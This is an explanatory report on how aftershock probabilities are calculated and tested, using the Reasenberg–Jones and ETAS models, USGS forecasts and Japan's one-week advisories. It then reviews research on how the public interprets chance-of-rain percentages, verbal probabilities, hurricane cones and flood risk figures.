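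Under the Gutenberg–Richter law, an aftershock can be larger than the mainshock. This happens occasionally, and seismologists then rename the earlier earthquake a foreshock. According to USGS, about 5% of earthquakes are followed within a week by a larger one nearby. The Caltech seismologist Lucy Jones told MyNewsLA (*Aftershocks Appear to Taper Off One Day After the 5.0-Magnitude Quake*, 2026) that foreshocks look no different from other earthquakes, so seismologists can't use their appearance to raise or lower the 5%.

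### From a rate to a percentage

In 1989 Jones and her colleague Paul Reasenberg combined the two rules. In their formula, the rate of aftershocks of at least magnitude *M*, after a mainshock of magnitude *M*ₘ, is

rate per day = 10^(*a* + *b* × (*M*ₘ − *M*)) × (*t* + *c*)^(−*p*)

For an average California sequence they gave *a* = −1.67, *b* = 0.91, *c* = 0.05 and *p* = 1.08. Adding up the rate from day *T*₁ to day *T*₂ gives the expected number of such aftershocks:

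*N* = 10^(*a* + *b* × (*M*ₘ − *M*)) × ((*T*₁ + *c*)^(1 − *p*) − (*T*₂ + *c*)^(1 − *p*)) ÷ (*p* − 1)

If the aftershocks are independent of one another, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−*N*), where *N* is the expected number in the period. The same formula applies to earthquakes that occur at a constant rate.

Eighteen hours after the Manhattan Beach earthquake, the formula gives a 31% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 4 or larger in the following week. *T*₁ is 0.75 days and *T*₂ is 7.75 days. The first factor is 10^(−0.76), or 0.174, and the second is 2.12, so the expected number of such earthquakes is 0.37. The table compares the formula's results with the percentages that the USGS issued at that point, which Grace L. (2026) reported in *Manhattan Beach Earthquake*.

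| Chance of an aftershock of magnitude 4 or more | Next day | Next week | Next month | Next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with the 1989 averages | 13% | 31% | 43% | 58% |
| USGS forecast | 12% | 33% | 51% | 78% |

The formula and the USGS forecast give similar probabilities for the first week. The chance of an earthquake larger than the first in that week was 4.4% by the formula and 3.8% in the USGS forecast. The USGS figures for a month and a year are higher than the formula's, probably because the USGS's current parameters make the aftershock rate fall more slowly.

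The tenfold rule is hard to see in percentages because they can't exceed 100. After the magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Kamchatka, Russia, in July 2025, USGS gave one-week chances of 96% for an aftershock of magnitude 6 or more, 24% for magnitude 7 or more and 2% for magnitude 8 or more. Those chances correspond to about 3.2, 0.27 and 0.02 expected aftershocks, which fall by a factor of 12 to 14 at each step. Rounding explains some of the difference from ten.

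### How the US forecast changes

Each USGS percentage is the chance of at least one earthquake above the threshold anywhere in a region around the mainshock within a day, a week, a month or a year. The size of the region depends partly on the mainshock's magnitude. The agency doesn't map which parts of the region are most at risk.

According to USGS (2021), the first automatic forecast appears 20 minutes after the mainshock and uses only the mainshock's magnitude and the averages for similar regions. From four hours on, forecasts also use the number of aftershocks so far. Four of these later forecasts appear on the first day, then one a day for two weeks, then gradually fewer until a last one after a year. The Manhattan Beach figures in the table came from the 18-hour update.

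The early aftershocks mainly change the estimate of *a*. The USGS usually leaves *b*, *p* and *c* at their averages, because its scientists have found that fitting more than one parameter to a single sequence can be unstable. If a sequence has produced twice as many aftershocks as average, its *a* is 0.3 higher than the regional average. Using that value would double every expected number of aftershocks, but the forecast uses a value between it and the regional average.

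This adjustment probably explains why the chance of a larger earthquake fell so little at Manhattan Beach. It was about 5% in the first forecast. At the 1989 rate of decline, 18 hours alone would have cut it to a little over 2%, but the USGS put it at 3.8%. The average formula gives 0.6 aftershocks of magnitude 4 or more in the first day after such a mainshock, and there were three. Jones called the sequence a bit more active than average but well within the normal range (Silverman 2026, *Los Angeles earthquake*).

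An engineer who has to enter a damaged building needs the chance of strong shaking at that building during the visit, which is much smaller than the chance of an aftershock somewhere in the region in a week. *Estimating aftershock risk for entry into earthquake-damaged buildings* (2026), from the USGS, calculates how long to wait until that chance falls to a chosen limit, such as 0.4%. If the chance is 1% for a one-hour visit one day after the mainshock, Omori's law lowers it to 0.4% for the same visit about two and a half days after the mainshock.

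### Earthquakes that trigger other earthquakes

The Reasenberg–Jones formula treats every aftershock as the product of one mainshock. But a large aftershock often sets off a burst of its own, and the rate rises again. The epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS) model, which the Japanese statistician Yosihiko Ogata published in 1988, allows every earthquake to trigger others, as each patient in an epidemic can infect more people:

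rate now = background rate + sum over all past earthquakes of *K* × 10^(*α* × (*M*ᵢ − *M*₀)) ÷ (*t* − *t*ᵢ + *c*)^*p*

Each past earthquake *i*, of magnitude *M*ᵢ and time *t*ᵢ, adds aftershocks at a rate that declines according to the Omori–Utsu law. *M*₀ is the smallest magnitude the model includes, and *α* sets how steeply the number of triggered aftershocks rises with magnitude. If *α* and *b* are both 1, a magnitude 5 triggers ten times as many aftershocks as a magnitude 4, but magnitude 4s are ten times as common, so together they trigger as many as the magnitude 5s. Forecasters therefore want a record that includes small earthquakes. The background rate accounts for earthquakes that no earlier one triggered.

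To get a percentage, a computer simulates the coming week thousands of times. It draws random times and magnitudes for the earthquakes triggered by past ones, then for the earthquakes those trigger, and so on until no more fall within the week. The chance of a magnitude 4 is the share of simulated weeks that contain one.

Triggered earthquakes come in bursts, so their average number isn't enough to give the chance of at least one. Suppose that 10,000 simulated weeks contain 4,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more, an average of 0.4 a week. If the earthquakes were independent, about 33% of the weeks would have at least one. If they always came in pairs within the same week, at most 2,000 weeks would have any, and the chance would be at most 20%.

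A simulated week serves the same purpose as a member of a weather ensemble, but it is a random draw from a statistical model fitted to past earthquakes, not a solution of the equations of motion. The simulated weeks are independent draws from one known distribution, unlike ECMWF's members, but running more of them does not correct a wrong value of *K*.

SCEC's *4.32, 18 km WSW of Johannesburg, CA* (2026), a report from a California earthquake research centre, gives probabilities with misleading precision. In July, after a magnitude 4.3 earthquake in the Mojave Desert, it gave a 27.310% chance of a magnitude 3 or more within a week and a 3.569% chance of a magnitude 4. Three decimals would fit a count out of 100,000 simulations, but the sampling error on the smaller figure would still be about 0.06 percentage points, and the uncertainty about the model is much greater. Unusually, the probabilities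 cover only earthquakes that the sequence triggers, excluding any that would have happened anyway.

Forecasters can also work without a formula. *The Past Holds the Key to the Future of Aftershock Forecasting* (USGS, 2018) describes how the USGS scientists Nicholas van der Elst and Morgan Page tried forecasting the rest of a sequence from the outcomes of past sequences that had a similar number of aftershocks at the same stage. Matching on so few features leaves many more cases than searching for a past day with the same weather.

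### Japan's one-week advisories

Japan's authorities use a simpler count when a large earthquake strikes near a fault that could produce a much larger one. On 8 December 2025 a magnitude 7.5 earthquake struck off Aomori, in northern Japan, at 11:15 p.m. Less than three hours later the Japan Meteorological Agency issued an advisory that an earthquake of about magnitude 8 or more was likelier than usual in the coming week. Yamaguchi (2025) reported that officials put the chance at about 1% and said this was not a prediction. The usual chance is about 0.1% a week. No such earthquake came, and the agency lifted the advisory after a week. It issued another for the same coast, again putting the chance at 1%, after a magnitude 7.7 earthquake on 20 April 2026.

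The reference class is earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more anywhere in the world. About 15 occur each year, so a century of records includes roughly 1,500. A rate of 1% means that about 15 of these were followed by a much larger earthquake nearby within a week. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be 0.7% or 1.3%. Japan's record alone would be far too short to estimate it.

Pooling the world's earthquakes also ignores differences in their magnitude. By the Gutenberg–Richter law, a magnitude 7.7 should be about five times as likely as a magnitude 7.0 to be followed by a magnitude 8, because it produces about five times as many aftershocks of every size. The 1% is an average over both, so it is probably too low for a magnitude 7.7 and too high for a magnitude 7.0.

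A 1% chance of a magnitude 8 is ten times the usual level, but a magnitude 8 will still probably not follow. About one in 1,000 ordinary weeks would bring a magnitude 8 to that coast, compared with about ten in 1,000 weeks that begin with a magnitude 7. The advisory suits small precautions, and officials asked residents to keep an emergency bag ready so that they could run, rather than to leave home in advance. The contrast was larger at Manhattan Beach. The Los Angeles Basin had last had a magnitude 5 in March 2014, about 660 weeks earlier, so the 3.8% chance of a still larger one was about 25 times the weekly rate of such earthquakes in the whole basin.

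Japanese authorities issued a Nankai Trough advisory in August 2024 after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake off Kyushu, at the trough's western end. They put the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more within a week at about 0.5%, or one in several hundred. The size of that increase depends on which 30-year probability is used. At a constant rate, a 70% chance over 30 years is about 0.08% a week and a 40% chance is about 0.03%, so the risk had risen about sixfold or fifteenfold. No great earthquake followed. According to ABC7's *Japan issues advisory for a possible megaquake following 7.5-magnitude temblor* (2025), the 2024 advisory's ambiguity led to panic buying, cancelled events and closed businesses.

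Most great earthquakes would come without an advisory. Off northern Japan, a 0.1% weekly chance means about one great earthquake every 19 years. The agency issued two advisories there between December 2022, when the system began, and April 2026. If it issued one every two years and 1% of them were followed by a great earthquake, an advisory would precede a great earthquake about once in 200 years, so roughly nine in ten great earthquakes would strike with no advisory in force. The March 2011 earthquake would have been an exception, since a magnitude 7.3 preceded the magnitude 9.1 by two days. The 2025 Kamchatka earthquake would have struck after a one-week advisory expired, because the magnitude 7.4 that preceded it came nine days earlier.

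### How the forecasts have done

The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international group, runs competing models on the same regions and compares their forecasts with what happens. For a model that simulates sequences, *A combining earthquake forecasting model between deep learning and Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence* (2023) lists four tests, comparing real and simulated earthquakes by number, magnitude, location and overall fit. The number test works like a rank histogram. If real days often have more earthquakes than nearly all of the 10,000 simulations of those days, the model's rate is too low.

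Aftershock forecasts can be compared with a model that gives the same chance every day. *High Resolution Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts for California* (2009) built one from the locations of past earthquakes. California had averaged 0.177 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more a day, so a constant rate gives a 16% chance of at least one on any day. An ETAS model using the same map of background activity had a gain of about six, which means roughly that its rates were six times as high at the places and on the days where earthquakes struck. The researchers had tuned the model on past forecasts, so this was an easier test than forecasting the future. Even with a sixfold gain, the chance in most places is tiny. CSEP's California map has nearly 7,700 squares, each about 10 km across. In a square with the average rate, the daily chance would rise from about 1 in 43,000 to 1 in 7,000.

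Models can also fail to provide a forecast for some earthquakes. Between September 2007 and the tests in *Residual analysis methods for space–time point processes* (2012), 85 earthquakes of that size struck the California region. CSEP's ETAS model had a forecast in place for all 85, while STEP, another model that builds on the Reasenberg–Jones formula, had one for 83.

It is less clear how much ETAS improves on a single Omori–Utsu decline. *Testing the forecasting skills of aftershock models using a Bayesian framework* (2023) compared the two on five well-known aftershock sequences. ETAS did consistently well on tests of whether forecasts matched the data, while the simpler law failed them for some periods. Neither model was clearly better in direct comparisons.

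More elaborate models had not beaten ETAS in tests up to 2024. *EarthquakeNPP* (2024) tested several neural networks on California earthquakes, and none did better. *Aftershock forecasting* (Hardebeck, Llenos and colleagues, 2024) reports that forecasts based on how a mainshock changes the stress on nearby faults sometimes match the statistical models but don't outperform them. Forecasting experts surveyed by Mizrahi and colleagues called ETAS a good default but were reluctant to endorse particular models or tests.

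As with the long-term tests, the evidence comes mostly from small earthquakes. Among 85 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more, the Gutenberg–Richter law predicts on average fewer than one of magnitude 6 or more. Japan's 1% would take even longer to check against its own record. At one advisory every two years, 100 advisories would take 200 years, and only one would be expected to precede a great earthquake.

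## How people read these percentages

Even a perfectly calibrated percentage can mislead someone who thinks it refers to a different event. In the 1970s some American meteorologists wanted to drop the chance of rain from public forecasts because surveys showed that many people couldn't say what it meant. Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980), in *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, pointed out that those surveys had tested only whether people knew which event the percentage described, not whether they understood the percentage itself.

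### The number or the event

In May 1979 the researchers gave a questionnaire to 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, most of them students who had answered an advertisement in a campus newspaper. Most understood the number itself. For a forecast of 80%, 90% of them picked the right paraphrase from four options. The most common mistake about a 20% forecast was to expect rain on exactly two of ten such occasions, rather than about two.

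Respondents had much more trouble identifying the event that the percentage refers to. Only 39% chose the official meaning, the chance of rain at any one point in the forecast area, while 56% chose the chance of rain somewhere in the area. Pre-tests in other American towns were more evenly split, with 51% choosing a point and 43% an area. Professional forecasters had been almost as divided a few years earlier.

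People were no better at reading a forecast without a percentage. When it said only that "precipitation is likely today", 28% chose the point meaning, compared with 39% when the forecast gave a percentage. The sample was so small that this difference could be due to chance. Two-thirds of the respondents found a number more useful than words.

### A survey in five cities

In the autumn of 2002, Gigerenzer and colleagues surveyed 750 people in public places in five cities, asking them to imagine a forecast of a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. Respondents picked the best and the worst of three meanings: that it will rain tomorrow in 30% of the region, that it will rain tomorrow for 30% of the time, or that it will rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow. The researchers counted only the last as correct.

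| City | People | Chances of rain in the mass media | Most popular meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 103 | Since 1965 | Days (about two-thirds) |
| Amsterdam | 117 | Since 1975 | Time |
| Berlin | 219 | Since the late 1980s | Time |
| Milan | 203 | Only on the internet | Time |
| Athens | 108 | None | Time, with the choices fairly evenly split |

In the four European cities, between a fifth and a third of people chose days, and more people rated that answer the worst than rated time or region the worst. One person in Milan called a percentage of days "most absurd". In New York, about a quarter chose time and only a few chose region.

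When people explained the forecast in their own words, most just restated the number. Several in New York and Berlin thought that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain. A woman in Berlin said that 30 of every 100 clouds would be black.

Gigerenzer and colleagues found only weak evidence for their expectation that people learn the meaning from years of seeing such forecasts. Respondents in Amsterdam did no better than those in Berlin, although Amsterdam had had percentage forecasts for more than a decade longer. Across individuals, the share of a person's life spent with these forecasts had a correlation of 0.2 with choosing the "days" interpretation, so it accounted for only about 4% of the variation.

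The official explanations may not have helped. The Dutch weather service's website matched a 30–70% chance with both "possible" and "in some places", which mixes how likely the rain is with how much of the country it will reach. The website of Sirmione, an Italian lakeside town, warned readers against the time and region meanings but said that 70% was the chance of rain "somewhere in this region", an answer Murphy and colleagues had marked wrong.

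The survey's list of answers didn't include this mistake, so someone who thought that rain would fall somewhere in New York on three days out of ten would have chosen "days" and been counted as correct. In Eugene, where the list did include it, only 3% chose the time meaning and 3% the region meaning.

### Is "30% of the region" wrong?

Gigerenzer and colleagues reject outright the idea that the percentage is the share of the region that will get rain. Snopes also rejected it in 2023, when viral videos were spreading it. But the chance of rain for an area does equal the share of the area that should get wet, averaged over many such forecasts. The people who chose the region meaning were wrong to apply that average to tomorrow alone.

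Suppose a front has a 30% chance of reaching a county and would wet all of it. The whole county gets rain on three such days out of ten and stays dry on the other seven. The average coverage is 30%, but rain never falls on just 30% of the county. The St. Louis winter that Winkler and Murphy studied was close to this, with five gauges across the city usually all wet or all dry. "It will rain tomorrow in 30% of the region" would be true if showers were certain to form and cover that much, but people can't tell from the percentage alone whether to expect such a day.

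The mistake makes little difference to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. If she thinks showers will wet 30% of the county but has no idea where, she will still give her own street a 30% chance of rain, which is correct. The mistake matters more to someone organising events all over the county, who would wrongly conclude that at least one of them was sure to get wet. It also affects how people judge forecasters, because someone who expects rain on 30% of the county will think the forecast was wrong if the whole county stays dry or all of it gets wet.

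A 30% chance of rain doesn't mean that it will rain 30% of the time, even on average, because the percentage doesn't depend on how long the rain lasts. If it rains on 30% of days, for three hours out of twelve each time, rain falls 7.5% of the time on average.

The survey also asked how high the chance of rain would have to be before people took an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average was 55.9% for people who chose days, 53.5% for those who chose time and 50.6% for those who chose region. As one would expect, people who thought that rain was certain would take an umbrella at a slightly lower percentage, but the differences are small.

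### The wording of the question

The share of people judged to understand a chance of rain depends heavily on the test. *Not as gloomy as we thought* (2018), by the psychologists Marie Juanchich and Miroslav Sirota, describes an earlier study that asked the same people two similar multiple-choice questions. The correct answer to both was that it rains on the stated percentage of days like the one forecast. On one question, 29% chose this answer, on the other 19% did, and only 7% chose it on both.

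Juanchich and Sirota suspected that people were avoiding the days answer because it is hard to picture. They asked 92 Americans to rate five possible meanings, and the days answer was rated the least comprehensible, useful and correct. They then replaced it with the statement that it will rain according to 30% of "the ensemble of tomorrow's forecasts". Among 114 other Americans, 67% of those who picked one of the listed meanings chose this one. In an earlier study of a similar group, 53% had chosen the days version.

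Part of the 14-point gain may not be real. In a pilot study, 29% of people thought the new wording referred to a number of forecasters. The main study didn't list that meaning as a separate answer, so anyone who believed that 30% of forecasters expected rain could have chosen the new answer and been counted as correct. Another question in the study avoided this problem by asking what was uncertain about tomorrow. In response, 73% said it might not rain at all, 17.5% thought rain was certain but its location wasn't, and 7% thought rain was certain but its duration wasn't. The participants were younger and better educated than Americans in general.

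Researchers can also misstate the event a percentage refers to. Juanchich and Sirota describe the chance of rain as mainly the share of simulations with at least 1 mm anywhere in the forecast area, which differs from the American definition in both threshold and place. *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities*, a review of 327 studies by Ripberger, Bell and colleagues (2020) for the US weather service, gives the generally accepted meaning as rain "somewhere in the forecast area" on that share of days, the same answer that 56% of people in Eugene gave.

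### Attempts to explain the forecast better

Gigerenzer and colleagues blamed the confusion on the missing reference class. They suggested adding a sentence saying that the percentage doesn't refer to how long, where or how much it will rain, and that some rain follows 3 out of 10 forecasts of 30%. They didn't test this remedy. Juanchich and Sirota (2016), in *How to improve people's interpretation of probabilities of precipitation*, tested a similar one in two studies with 1,337 people from Britain and the United States. Naming the reference class helped only when the forecast also specified the area it covered.

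That result supports both sides of an old disagreement. Murphy and colleagues argued that people needed to be told which event the percentage refers to, while Gigerenzer and colleagues argued that they needed to be told the reference class. Readers apparently need both, since "three out of ten days like tomorrow" doesn't specify where the rain has to fall.

Another remedy is to state the chance that it will stay dry. The University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009) describes three experiments by the psychologist Susan Joslyn and her colleagues with more than 450 students. The researchers asked for how much of the time and over how much of the region it would rain. The right answer to both questions was "can't tell from this forecast", but only 43% of students got both right in the first experiment, which also tested icons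 such as pie charts and bar graphs. Students who answered wrongly were more likely to say they would wear a hooded jacket or carry an umbrella.

In the last experiment, some students saw the usual forecast, some saw it with a pie chart, and some also read the chance of no rain. Overall, 52% answered correctly. Students who read the chance of no rain had significantly lower odds of a mistake, though the university didn't report how much lower. The effect makes sense, because an 80% chance of no rain is hard to reconcile with the belief that rain is certain. Stating the chance of no rain won't correct someone who thinks the forecast is about rain anywhere in the area, since such rain might not fall either.

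None of these remedies has cleared up the confusion. Juanchich and Sirota judged in 2018 that attempts to explain the forecast better, including their own, had brought slight improvements at best.

### Words in place of numbers

Forecasters who distrust percentages usually use words instead, which people interpret even more loosely. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study in Scotland, asked what chance "likely" meant. Users of avalanche forecasts gave answers from below 10% to 100%. Of 19 professional forecasters, ten put "likely" at 50% or less, and one thought avalanches were "likely" if 8 slopes in 100 would release one.

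People also read the same phrase differently depending on the hazard. *Communicating Probability Forecasts* (Mylne, 2023), a review for the British weather service, gives the example of someone who takes a "slight chance" of showers to mean 1–5% and a "slight chance" of a hurricane to mean 10–15%. The US weather service uses "slight chance" for a 20% chance of rain.

Two phrases for the same chance can leave different impressions. The IPCC describes improbable outcomes with negative terms such as "unlikely". In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues compared such terms with positive ones such as "a small probability" in eight experiments with 4,150 people. Participants thought the negative terms reflected less agreement among scientists. Wording has a milder effect when the chance is given as a number. People tend to think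 a forecast of a 70% chance of sun is more accurate than one of a 30% chance of rain.

Mylne passes on Ripberger and colleagues' advice to put the number next to the words, as in "severe thunderstorms are possible (20% chance) this evening". The words help people who are uncomfortable with numbers, and the number keeps others from having to guess the probability. The evidence doesn't clearly favour "30%" over "3 in 10". Icon arrays, grids in which a share of the symbols is coloured in, often help people grasp medical risks, but weather forecasters rarely use them.

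### Decisions with and without percentages

People can misunderstand which event a percentage refers to and still use it well. A percentage lets each person choose their own threshold for acting, whereas a forecast of "dry" applies one threshold to everyone. Suppose covering a hay crop costs one farmer $100 and rain on uncovered hay costs her $500. Covering pays when the chance of rain is above 100 ÷ 500, or 20%. For a neighbour with the same crop but a $300 covering cost, it pays above 60%. Over 100 days with a 30% chance of rain, the first farmer would lose $10,000 by always covering and about $15,000 by never covering, while the neighbour would lose $30,000 and about $15,000. If a forecaster turned 30% into "dry", the neighbour would get the right advice, but the first farmer would lose about $50 a day more than if she had covered.

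Ripberger and colleagues report that nearly all the studies comparing percentage forecasts with single-value forecasts found better results with percentages, and cite 15 of them. In these studies, people who received percentages made better decisions, trusted the forecast more or understood it better. Greater trust alone is little evidence of better decisions. Ripberger and colleagues also note that experiments on how to present numbers rarely use representative samples of the whole population.

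Percentages don't confuse people partly because most people already assume that forecasts are uncertain. Several studies found that people given a single value, such as a high of 53°F, expect the actual value to differ from it. They may guess the size of the difference poorly, however, and a forecaster with an ensemble can estimate it better.

Percentages may also help people keep trusting warnings after a false alarm. The Society for Risk Analysis' *Bad weather warnings most effective if probability included, new research suggests* describes a University of Washington experiment on how false alarms affect people's willingness to take precautions. If no storm comes, that is an ordinary outcome for a 30% warning, but it makes a warning without a percentage look like a mistake.

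*Beyond Probabilities a Test of Fuzzy Trace Theory for Weather Communication* (2025) tested forecasts that paired numbers with a plain explanation of what they mean in practice. Most people preferred the combination, and in some situations it led more of them to take protective action. That isn't always the better decision, since covering hay at a 30% chance of rain, for example, can cost a farmer more on average than it saves.

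### Cones and 100-year floods

The hurricane cone widens because errors in the forecast position grow with time, but many people think the storm itself is growing. In experiments that the psychologist Lace Padilla and her colleagues published in 2017, people who saw a cone tended to think its width showed the hurricane's size. People who saw a set of possible tracks made this mistake less often, but overestimated the danger to a place if one of the tracks crossed it. Ripberger and colleagues found a similar trade-off in other studies. Pictures of ensembles make people more aware of unlikely outcomes but may distract some from the most likely one.

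People misread the cone in a different way from a chance of rain. Many viewers mistake it for a picture of the storm, so few ask how often the storm stays inside it.

The phrase "100-year flood" can lead people to treat an average interval as a fixed one and think that a town flooded last year is safe for the next 99. The best evidence is for a weaker form of this mistake. Two studies in Ripberger and colleagues' review found that when a forecast gives the chance of an event within some window, both experts and other people think the event is more likely towards the end of the window. A flood with the same chance every year is no more likely in the last year of the window than in the first.

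The mistake is worse for aftershocks, because the danger falls with time. In the week-long forecast for Manhattan Beach, the standard formula predicts about seven times as many aftershocks on the first day as on the last. Someone who relaxed at first and grew more careful towards the weekend would have been least careful when the danger was greatest.

The time window also affects how people feel about the same flood risk. The psychologist Carmen Keller and her colleagues reported in 2006 that people in Switzerland saw more danger in a flood risk stated for 30 years or more than in the same risk stated for one year. A 1% yearly chance is equivalent to a 26% chance over 30 years, but a house buyer with a 30-year mortgage is more likely to take the second figure seriously. The 30-year figure also discourages the idea that a "100-year flood" comes once every 100 years, since it gives the chance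 of one well before 100 years have passed.

### Two figures for the Nankai Trough

In September 2025, the Japanese government's earthquake committee replaced its single figure of about 80% with two ranges, 60–90% or higher and 20–50%. Tokyo Weekender, an English-language magazine, collected reactions from local officials. Takashi Namba, mayor of Shizuoka, called the gap between the ranges "extremely confusing" for citizens and asked the national government for a clearer explanation. Tatsuya Ito, mayor of Tokoname, feared the wider ranges would make people less prepared. An official in Wakayama prefecture expected confusion and said it was hard to predict how residents would react.

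These officials were guessing, within days of the announcement, how residents would respond. Research on other forecasts gives Ito's fear some support. Ripberger and colleagues describe a "trend effect", in which a moderate risk worries people less if forecasters have lowered it from high than if they have raised it from low. A resident who remembers 80% and now sees 20–50% may conclude that the danger has fallen, although only the committee's methods have changed. Many people are also unsure which values within a range are most likely, and the published ranges don't show this.

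An official in Kochi prefecture, which faces the trough, thought the prefecture would focus on the higher probability, as the committee recommends.
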